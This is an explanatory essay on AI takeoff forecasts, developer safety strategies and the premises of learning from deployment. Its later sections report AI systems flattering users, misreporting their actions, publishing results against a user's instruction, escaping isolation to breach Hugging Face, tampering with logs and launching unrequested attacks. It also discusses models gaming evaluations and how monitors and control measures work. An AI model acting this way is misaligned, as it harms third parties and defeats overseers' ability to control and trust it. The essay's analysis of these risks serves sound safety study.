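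Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to have much effect on the economy before it ended the world. He said that designing a vaccine already took only a day and getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that could design one in an hour would change little. He thought the same was true of houses and aeroplanes, where regulation was the main cost. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI could get around the bureaucracy altogether. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky predicted surprise catastrophes but not surprise profits, which left almost no predictions that could be tested in time to be useful.

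They did agree on a few signs. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth in world output in one year, clearly caused by widespread AI, would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. When the two talked again in November, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero, a system reported to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, as evidence for his own side. He thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. Two weeks earlier, he had also pointed out what he called an iota of evidence for Christiano.

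### The mathematics bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one formal bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms they agreed in November 2021. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

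Their reputations were at stake. If one person gives an event a 16% chance, another gives it 8%, and it happens, the first person's credibility doubles relative to the second's. If it doesn't happen, the second person's relative credibility rises by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano thought reasonable observers might update by less, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

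In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. People disputed some details of the bet, including whether it covered an AI built by the end of 2025 or only one built before that summer's contest. A comment apparently by Christiano on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had argued for the stricter reading. The market resolved to yes, and according to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result.

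Yudkowsky won, though he too had thought the event unlikely. The implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had written beforehand that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit the pace of AI more than the steady growth of models does. Losing would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he said he would learn little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, or about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

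Progress towards the medal was fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the contest, noted that Google's specialised system AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, one fewer than gold required. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Under Christiano's rule, problem 6 normally counted as the hardest. Both models failed it, so the contest did not contradict his 4% forecast.

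A medal is also a noisy measure. One commenter on the bet, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought a geometry solver alone could earn 14 of the 42 points, and that in a favourable year a specialised program might reach 35 without making any progress on the hardest problem. The 2025 results are more impressive because they came from general language models. Still, the pass mark makes steady improvement look like a breakthrough, much as the width of the Atlantic did for aircraft range. The bet shows that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would be good at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about whether the improvement was smooth, and the identical scores that two large companies achieved at nearly the same time look more like the result of close competition than of a secret advance by one of them.

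### MIRI: the same forecast, different strategies

MIRI changed its strategy more than once, although Yudkowsky's takeoff forecast barely changed. This suggests that beliefs about takeoff did not determine the institute's strategy.

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep new research private by default and publish a result only after a specific decision to do so. Soares worried that ideas which made AI easier to understand might also make it easier to build. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. A belief in sudden takeoff strengthens the worry about publishing, because a single missing insight could then carry a project over a threshold, whereas one more paper hardly matters if progress is the sum of thousands of small improvements. That connection is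 an inference, since somebody who expected gradual progress and didn't want to speed it up could have made the same choice.

In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had begun in 2017, and said its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. The following September, Yudkowsky wrote in his commentary that he had lost a lot of hope and saw nothing obvious he could do that would be likely to help. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. This change in priorities led to its later proposal for an international treaty.

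MIRI attributed this last change to the difficulty of alignment and the shortage of time, and its 2021 transcripts are consistent with that explanation. In them, Yudkowsky described a future that met Christiano's test, in which fairly crude AI persuades voters to open borders and allow more housing, world output doubles over four years, and real AGI arrives afterwards. He commented, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." A gradual takeoff would not have changed his conclusion, because he didn't believe the extra years would produce a solution or that everyone would hold back without one.

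His opinion of governments doesn't explain the change either. According to MIRI's summary of a September 2021 conversation, he predicted that governments would not prepare for AI, coordinate over it or otherwise engage with it competently, yet within two years he was asking them to stop it. Public concern had grown a great deal after ChatGPT's release, which may have made advocacy look less hopeless, and with the research stalled there was little to lose by trying.

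*Continuing the takeoffs debate* predicts that even settling the whole argument would change relatively little in AI safety work, because the gradual takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream forecast. This understates how much the answer matters to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it describes MIRI quite well.

### OpenAI: from withholding GPT-2 to learning by release

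OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer that said its view of takeoff changed its behaviour. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to generate fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

OpenAI later attributed the decision to its old picture of AGI as one discontinuous moment. It also compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, in which people who expected discontinuous progress saw a setback for safety and those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

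There are two reasons for caution about this account. OpenAI wrote it years afterwards, and the reason it gave in 2019 was misuse, which a company can worry about whatever it believes about takeoff. The GPT-2 release also looks less like the old policy than the account suggests. OpenAI published a small model, watched what people did with it and then published a larger one, which is already a form of iterative deployment. The change of view probably happened gradually.

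The second is that OpenAI had begun to need customers. It opened a for-profit arm in 2019, took a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft the same year, and in June 2020 started selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It said at the time that commercial products were one way to pay for its research, and that selling access through its own servers made misuse easier to stop. Those two reasons explain why OpenAI charged for GPT-3 and kept the model itself private after giving GPT-2 away. A belief in gradual progress explains only why a safety-minded company might release its models at all.

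OpenAI's work on making current models behave shows the same ambiguity. Christiano, who worked there until 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to build ChatGPT. It has since trained models to write critiques that help people notice flaws in other models' work, and used the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's own alignment. This work is good practice for later systems if they resemble present ones, as gradualists expect. It also makes a better product, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Since safety and profit both called for this work, it is hard to tell which mattered more to OpenAI.

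Belief in gradual takeoff permits a strategy of commercial release but does not require one. Christiano held that belief firmly, and in 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that began with theoretical research and sold nothing. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan is better evidence that the belief can shape a research agenda, because it lists approximate continuity among its assumptions and says what the company would have to reconsider if that assumption proved false.

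The motives can be told apart only by a decision on which they conflict. Holding back GPT-2 cost OpenAI little, since it had no product to sell. Its pause in September 2026 was expensive by its own account, but the conduct of its agents prompted that pause, and OpenAI announced no change in its view of takeoff.

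## Learning from deployment as a safety strategy: the argument and its premises

OpenAI's argument for releasing its models can be judged separately from its motives. Its 2025 statement gives three purposes for iterative deployment, which are learning about safety and misuse, giving society time to adapt, and letting people use the technology. The argument depends mostly on the first. OpenAI doesn't believe researchers can foresee every alignment problem from theory, so it prefers small steps and constant measurement to planning backwards from an imagined end state.

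For deployment to make the next system safer, five things have to be true:

1. The next system resembles the present one closely enough for lessons to carry over.
2. Failures show themselves.
3. The early failures are survivable.
4. The developer has time to fix them before the next system exists.
5. The developer acts on what it learns.

If one of these premises is false, releasing a model may still be useful and profitable, but it does much less to make the next model safer.

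### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan makes the same argument and states more of its assumptions. For most risks, the plan recommends "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a system in stages, watches for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, and then adds measures to address the ones that appear. Shah and colleagues think early rules often backfire, and point out that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

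DeepMind makes an exception to learning from deployment for severe harm, meaning an incident bad enough to significantly harm humanity, because waiting for one before deciding how to prevent it would be too dangerous. Its precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Early preparation has little evidence to go on, so some of the work will turn out to be useless. DeepMind therefore works now on dangers that could arise from foreseeable improvements and defers the rest, including those specific to superintelligence, until it knows more. This is reasonable only if it can recognize a deferred danger before it arrives.

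Five background assumptions support the plan:

| Assumption | What it means | What DeepMind does because of it |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Developers keep improving AI through learning and search, with more computing power and data | Concentrates on safety methods that fit today's training process |
| No human ceiling | AI doesn't stop improving when it matches the most capable people | Uses AI to help people oversee AI |
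| Uncertain timelines | Powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefers methods it could put in place at short notice |
| Accelerating improvement | Automated research could speed itself up | Expects AI to do more of the safety work |
| Approximate continuity | Abilities make no large jumps relative to inputs | Tests its methods as models improve, and prepares only for the next several scales of model |

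Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If the current paradigm stalls, much of DeepMind's safety research loses its relevance, but much of the danger also goes away. If a different paradigm replaces it, Shah and colleagues say they would have to reconsider their approach fundamentally. But they define the paradigm loosely. Albanie told Filan that abandoning transformers, the design behind today's language models, wouldn't break the assumption that the current paradigm continues, whereas building AI by uploading human brains would.

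DeepMind says acceleration is possible but does not claim that economists agree about it. One study Shah and colleagues review puts 20% annual growth at least a century away. Another gives a median estimate of three years between AI that can do 20% of human cognitive work and AI that can do nearly all of it. In a survey, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. A fast takeoff only needs to be plausible to be worth planning for.

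A jump in capability would leave developers no intermediate systems to study, however many researchers they had. If AI went in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, Shah and colleagues think it very likely that they would have failed to foresee some major problem. With acceleration, a developer still passes through the intermediate systems, even if each exists for only a few days, and enough automated researchers could in principle study every one of them.

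Jumps also make protection more expensive, because developers need wider safety margins when progress is less predictable. Shah and colleagues say developers might make emergency efforts after an occasional surprise, but consider this unsustainable as a general strategy. They say adequate protection would be economically infeasible if progress were completely unpredictable.

DeepMind's response to accelerating AI progress is to use AI to speed up safety work. In the near term, AI can write code for experiments, create datasets and help score other models' outputs. Safety and capabilities research both involve these tasks, so DeepMind expects AI to speed them up at roughly the same rate. It doesn't know whether this will last. If AI turns out to help capabilities research much more, DeepMind says it may have to invest more in applying AI to safety.

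Once AI systems are better researchers than people, the plan is for each aligned system to help align its successor, which DeepMind calls bootstrapping. DeepMind tries to train models to be aligned, and it uses monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if that fails. Only the training makes bootstrapping possible, because even if monitoring and restricted access keep a misaligned model from doing serious harm, nobody can rely on that model to try its best at aligning the next one. It could also sabotage research that people find hard to check.

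The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* (2025), praised the company for publishing its plan but called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had looked like jumps from the outside, and he expected more and bigger jumps once AI sped up AI research. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that they intended their approach to handle larger jumps than those, and that a release can look sudden to users even when progress inside the company was continuous. The author added that they could be wrong about discontinuous jumps.

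Mowshowitz's complaint that DeepMind had no real plan for a sudden jump in capabilities is harder to answer than his complaint about past models. He thought it reasonable to plan mostly for continuity, but as he read it, the plan for a jump was to push a big red alarm button. DeepMind would still have to decide who may push it, on what evidence, and what happens next. After a jump there would be little time to decide this and strong pressure to carry on, so he wanted firm commitments beforehand. He is right, and the gap should be fairly easy to close, since a company can decide who has the authority to stop without knowing what the jump will look like.

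### Lessons that carry over

The first premise holds only if each system is a small step up in ability from the last. The time between systems doesn't matter, because a developer could learn a lot from a model that existed for a week if its successor were only slightly better.

The main objection, which Yudkowsky made to Christiano, is that a slightly better model may behave very differently because it can get away with more. Mowshowitz also expects abrupt changes in behaviour when a new strategy becomes worth trying, even if the underlying abilities grow smoothly.

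DeepMind replies that a developer doesn't need to extrapolate far. It can test each model afresh, and Shah and colleagues think overseers have enough advantages to supervise a system moderately more capable than themselves, though not a superintelligence. OpenAI also claims only that lessons from earlier models are useful. The reply seems strong enough for ordinary faults, which usually recur in similar forms across generations. It is weaker for behaviour that benefits a model only above some level of ability, because earlier models below that level gain nothing from it and so may not show it.

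Lessons about which dangers to worry about can also go out of date. DeepMind deferred work on goal drift, in which an AI's goals change as it learns new things during use, partly because models seemed much worse than people at picking up new skills from a few examples. The ARC-AGI puzzles test this ability, and by July 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, had verified a score of 98% on the original version for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's own models. This doesn't show that goal drift has begun, but one of DeepMind's reasons for deferring the work had become much weaker in little more than a year. The change shows why it was important to keep monitoring this ability, as Shah and colleagues had said.

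### Failures that stay hidden

The best argument for releasing a model to the public, rather than just testing it, is that many more people will use it. Shah and colleagues expect that if a company overlooks one of its model's capabilities, users will probably discover it collectively.

Users are good at finding things a model does openly, but they are much less likely to notice that it behaves well only when it suspects a test. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, expects that AI at around human level will be able to influence the result of any evaluation it recognises, without writing out the reasoning that would give it away. Developers therefore need a period when models are capable enough to misbehave but too clumsy to hide it. This period could last several model generations in a gradual takeoff, but it might not exist in a sudden one.

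Bowman's response is a proposal he calls "bumpers", after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, he accepts that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work, and proposes that they get very good at noticing when one has failed. The developer trains a model and audits it at several points, using methods such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If there is a warning sign, researchers look for the approximate cause, undo as much of the training as necessary and try again. When the warnings stop, the developer releases the model and keeps monitoring it, repeating the process if new warning signs appear.

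Anthropic has already done a small version of this. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found signs that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and partly corrected the problem by adjusting the training. Bowman doesn't think any single detection method is reliable enough, but he thinks half a dozen, each built to a high standard, should catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in any plausible early AGI.

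The weakness, which he acknowledges, is that repeating the process selects for models that pass the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests pass every sound model and miss one misaligned model in twenty. If half of all training attempts produce a sound model, a model that passes is sound about 95% of the time. If only one attempt in fifty does, a model that passes is sound about 29% of the time. A developer whose model passes after thirty failures should suspect that sound models are rare and that this one probably isn't sound. The odds are worse if the corrections have made misaligned models harder to detect.

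Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his proposed methods could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without ruining them. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many. The proposal is convincing as a way to catch developers' accidental mistakes. How well it works against a model that is trying to evade the tests depends on how independent the methods are. For this reason, he also wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether any can evade every test.

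### Failures that people can survive

Learning from failures also requires that systems produce small failures before they can produce enormous ones. Smooth progress in ability doesn't guarantee this, because the requirement is about the consequences of AI. DeepMind's exception for severe harm implies that a release could be disastrous even if every previous release taught the developer something.

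OpenAI's answer is to release less as the danger grows. It says it may test a model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users or constrained environments, or release technologies the AI has developed but not the AI itself. It also says that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, requires special care because malicious people could modify the model. A company can withdraw a faulty model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people already have.

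These measures make sense, but they reduce the evidence from deployment as well as the danger. A hundred vetted testers will find fewer strange behaviours than a hundred million customers. A company that releases a drug designed by its AI will learn a lot about the drug but very little about the AI. So as models become more dangerous, developers learn less from deploying them and rely more on their own tests.

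Restricted release is also the closest thing in OpenAI's statement to a plan for sudden progress. If OpenAI stopped believing in continuous progress, it would presumably return to something like its old GPT-2 policy. Anyone who agrees with MIRI that the decisive failure will leave nobody able to correct it would consider extra caution with weaker systems insufficient.

### Enough time for a fix

Approximate continuity does not support the premise that developers will have time to learn from deployment. DeepMind assumes nothing about how fast AI will advance in calendar time, and that speed affects whether a fix is ready before the next system.

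Filan imagined DeepMind needing new safeguards every three days and then every day and a half, too fast for its staff. Albanie was counting on AI to do the safety work by then, but he thought it highly plausible that progress would be held up because nobody could make a strong enough safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe).

A thousand automated researchers might diagnose a fault and test a remedy in an afternoon, but they can do much less to shorten the time a fault takes to surface in ordinary use, which depends on customers, attackers and unusual circumstances. If a problem typically appears after two months of public use and a new system is ready every month, the next system will be ready before the problem appears, however much automated research the developer does. The developer would have to rely on simulated use, which works only if the model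 behaves the same way in a simulation. Automated safety research may make the broader strategy of testing and correcting workable, but it helps much less with learning from deployment.

Another reply is that takeoff won't be that fast. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the time AI needs to complete one round of improving its successor. Ord shows that progress can't approach infinity by a finite date unless this time falls rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential, and a minimum time per round helps only if it is long enough. If each round takes at least a month, the developer is guaranteed only a month, which is little help when a fix takes five months.

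Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI is improving itself but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still selected the research goals in August 2026. So developers may still have time to correct mistakes for now. But this depends on conditions that can change, which developers can monitor, and a plan that relies on having that time should specify how short it may become before the developer slows down.

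### Acting on the evidence

A developer can learn exactly what is wrong with one model and release the next anyway. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post suspected that if a published safety plan ever got in the way of building the most capable model, the company would ignore it, find a loophole or amend it. Shah and colleagues write that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much.

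Gradual progress supports this premise less than the others, and may even weaken it. Where progress is smooth because many companies are pushing equally hard, rivals are close behind, and a company that pauses for two months can lose its lead. A company that had made a sudden leap could pause to take stock and still be ahead. Acceleration makes pausing harder, because rivals make more progress during each month of the pause. The premise therefore requires that a developer can make repairs before it loses its lead, or that something other than its own goodwill obliges it to stop.

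In *The Checklist*, Bowman wants companies to prepare for a pause in advance, so that the business can survive cancelling a major release. He also proposes a test for safety policies, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic about the dangers of AI. To pass, a policy should lead to safe behaviour, or at least to failures that everybody can see, even if another developer adopts it and puts someone in charge who thinks AGI safety concerns are mostly nonsense.

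Anthropic has since loosened its own policy. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI did make a costly pause in September 2026, but only after its agents had misbehaved. Published intentions are not very strong evidence for this premise, which would be much safer to rely on if outsiders could enforce those intentions.

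### Slow adoption as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, look for gradual change outside the laboratories. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their complaint that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

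AI capabilities could advance quickly while their economic impact arrives slowly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a new capability takes time to affect the economy because companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. If that is right, society has time to learn even if an individual developer has little. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says institutions will still have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee, so "normal" does not mean predictable. The recommended policy is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is decisive.

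The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies, and that the effects may be gradual only at first. A more specific problem is that AI developers face almost none of the limits that slow adoption elsewhere. A company that uses its own model for research doesn't need to market a product or wait for a regulator. At Anthropic, AI came to write most of the approved code within about 16 months. Adoption can therefore be slow in hospitals and law firms and still be very fast in the industry that determines how quickly AI improves.

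Criminals may not be slow to adopt AI either. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, and their separate argument about misuse rests on resilience instead of slow adoption. They report that many readers accept their claims about the economy but remain unconvinced about safety, which seems a fair reaction.

If capabilities leapt ahead, they would still expect the economy to absorb the change slowly. Their safety policy, however, would work only if governments had already invested in it. Otherwise, they warn, policymakers will be forced into extraordinary measures, such as trying to control who can have powerful AI. They consider such control more burdensome and less effective because it relies on a single chokepoint. Their argument for preparing early is strong, but they offer no good option for a government that didn't prepare.

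### What Bowman's plans would do in a jump

*The Checklist* divides the future into three chapters. In the first, developers prepare. The second begins when AI could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research, and developers start to use it for much of their safety work. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman lists no tasks for the third chapter because he thinks a developer that hasn't solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from major errors, so his plan requires developers to learn from their mistakes before it begins.

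Nearly everything therefore depends on how long the second chapter lasts. Today, a developer can test a model, leave a buffer and keep working for a while before it needs to test again. Bowman expects these buffers to become unsustainable in the second chapter. Developers will need to assess every significant advance, including new tricks that users discover, so the tests must be fast and largely automatic. Meanwhile, they will have to work out how to align a substantially superhuman AI.

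A commenter on *The Checklist* who has a similar plan would aim for more than three years between AI that people can safely trust with this work and the point at which competition requires a substantially superhuman system, and would use large amounts of AI labour to gain more time. Bowman forecasts that superhuman systems could follow within "just a few months or years". At the short end of that range, the plan requires solving the hardest problem in the field in about the time it takes to develop one new model.

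Bowman does warn that the second chapter may end abruptly. If it did, a developer following *The Checklist* would have to rely on whatever preparations it had made and pause until it had adequate safeguards, and he doesn't guarantee how long that would take. This is a better answer than DeepMind's because it at least specifies the action and its drawbacks. But it depends on a willingness to stop that Anthropic has since made conditional on its position in the race.

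"Bumpers" would fail sooner. Bowman designed it for AI at about the level of human experts, and he expects its main assumptions to start breaking down when models become substantially better than people at reasoning. Existing training methods may then stop producing aligned models, so the loop might never finish. If it did finish, the model might have found a way past the tests that no human would have thought of. He hopes developers will have trustworthy human-level AI by then to help find a better approach. If AI jumped from today's level straight past human level, developers would have the old tests, a model that could beat those tests, and no reliable AI assistants.

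## What deployment has taught developers, inside and outside the laboratory

Several OpenAI failures since April 2025 have published dates, so readers can check how long the company took to learn from each one and whether it changed anything as a result. The main cases below all come from OpenAI, partly because it has published more about its failures than most developers have, but Anthropic has had incidents too.

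### The over-flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, and users complained almost immediately. By 27 April the company agreed that something was wrong, and the next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained why it had released the new version. Its automated tests had looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery.

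Researchers had known for years that models trained on human approval tend to flatter, and OpenAI's own rules for its models prohibited flattery. The release revealed that nobody was checking for this known fault before launch. OpenAI promised to add flattery to its tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

Conditions for learning from deployment were about as good here as they could be. Anybody could see the fault in an ordinary conversation, hundreds of millions of people were having such conversations, and the company could replace the model on its own servers in a day.

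### The model that kept trying

In spring 2026, some OpenAI staff began using an unreleased model built to work on its own for very long periods. It disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained on 20 July that the model had also behaved in ways the company's tests had not captured. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it published research results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, after its user had told it to post them only inside the company.

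OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would never have approved. All of this would be hard to learn from short tests.

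The evidence that the fixes worked is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. It gave no figures, and safeguards should do well on the failures they were designed around. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity, but one seems more serious than that. It would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it failed only because the command timed out.

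Some of the effects were also permanent. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it. Six successive records on the public benchmark cited the model's method, including one set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was harmless, but the episode shows that a developer can't always undo what an internal model does.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately switched off some of their usual safeguards. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation began to coordinate, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

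*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, using AI-assisted defences. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so the next day. In this case, developers could learn from deployment only because the victim had good security.

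OpenAI immediately paused much of the work in which models could run code or reach the internet. In August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. Under the new monitoring rules described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a substantial expense and so a fairly good sign that the company took the lesson seriously.

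OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The designers knew what they were looking for, so this good result is not strong evidence that the system works.

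A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, whereas detection had previously taken nine days and the victim's help. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. But containment had failed again, about a month after OpenAI announced that it had tightened it.

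OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system in three stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating models, and its training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet. During internal deployment, when staff can connect a model to the internet, company messages and code, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on close monitoring. After public release, it adds protection against customer misuse. A separate system called Control Room, introduced on 9 November, can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room refuses all requests if it fails, and that every research job involving AI agents must have an approved safety case.

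That last rule, which requires researchers to have an approved safety case before running such a job, came six weeks after OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" on 28 September. Because the requirement came so soon, the safety cases it covers probably still fall some way short of what an aircraft manufacturer would mean by the term.

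### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model misreported its own actions more often than the previous version, although it was better at writing and long tasks.

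This is the clearest sign of a change in practice since GPT-4o. In 2025 OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts because its metrics were good, but seventeen months later it held back a more capable product because of the product's behavior. Politicians, regulators and journalists were watching by then, though, so we can't tell from this decision what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

The long-horizon model had shown the same fault in the spring, when its persistence made it both more useful and harder to contain. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. OpenAI had learned what to test for, and that knowledge carried over to the new model better than the remedy did.

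GPT-6 Astra, on sale since 3 September, had a related weakness. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an early version, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers don't get that version, but it did this several times as often as the older model even though OpenAI had worked hard over the summer to reduce this kind of behaviour.

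OpenAI intends to use GPT-6.1 Astra as the base for further training while it investigates the causes of the fault. If the fault comes from the base, later models trained from it may inherit it. If the fault then appears less often in tests, nobody will know whether further training removed it or only made it rarer there.

### How long the lessons took

| Case | Problem began | Developer noticed | Developer's public account | Remedy | Lag |
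|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April, fuller on 2 May | Old version back by 29 April | 5 days to remedy |
| Long-horizon model | By 11 May 2026 | Date unpublished | 20 July | Access restored "several weeks" before 20 July | At least 10 weeks to disclosure |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | New controls announced 18 August; Control Room 9 November | 9 days to notice; 38 and 121 days to remedies |
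| Internet access in training | 20 September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | Work halted for 11 days | About 5 days to disclosure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Date unpublished | In internal testing | 28 September 2026 | Release cancelled, cause still under study | Never reached the public |

The date for the long-horizon model comes from Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, which calculated that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. If "several weeks" means three to five, the company needed at least five to seven weeks to diagnose the problem, build safeguards and restore access.

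The GPT-4o fix was ready well before the next system, but the Hugging Face case is mixed. OpenAI announced its first set of controls 16 days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. By the time Control Room existed, however, GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for two months and OpenAI had finished enough of GPT-6.1 Astra to reject it.

Even the first set was ready in time partly because OpenAI delayed its work. It stopped some training for two weeks in August, held back its largest run until 28 August and halted again in September. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". These cases therefore support learning from deployment when developers are willing to stop, but give much less support to learning at full speed.

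### Who gets to learn

Only the GPT-4o failure happened in a product that the public could use, and it was probably the least dangerous of the five. The others were found during training, tests or internal use of models that outsiders couldn't examine. This matters for the argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt, because society was adapting to an older model.

OpenAI announced the long-horizon model's mathematical result around 20 May but did not describe the model's misbehaviour until two months later. In the meantime, people outside the company could learn that AI had become better at mathematics but not that it had become harder to contain. Disclosure was also slow after OpenAI models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that those incidents took place in June and became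 public in late September, a delay of roughly 12 to 17 weeks. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI apologised for not giving the Australian agencies its preliminary findings sooner.

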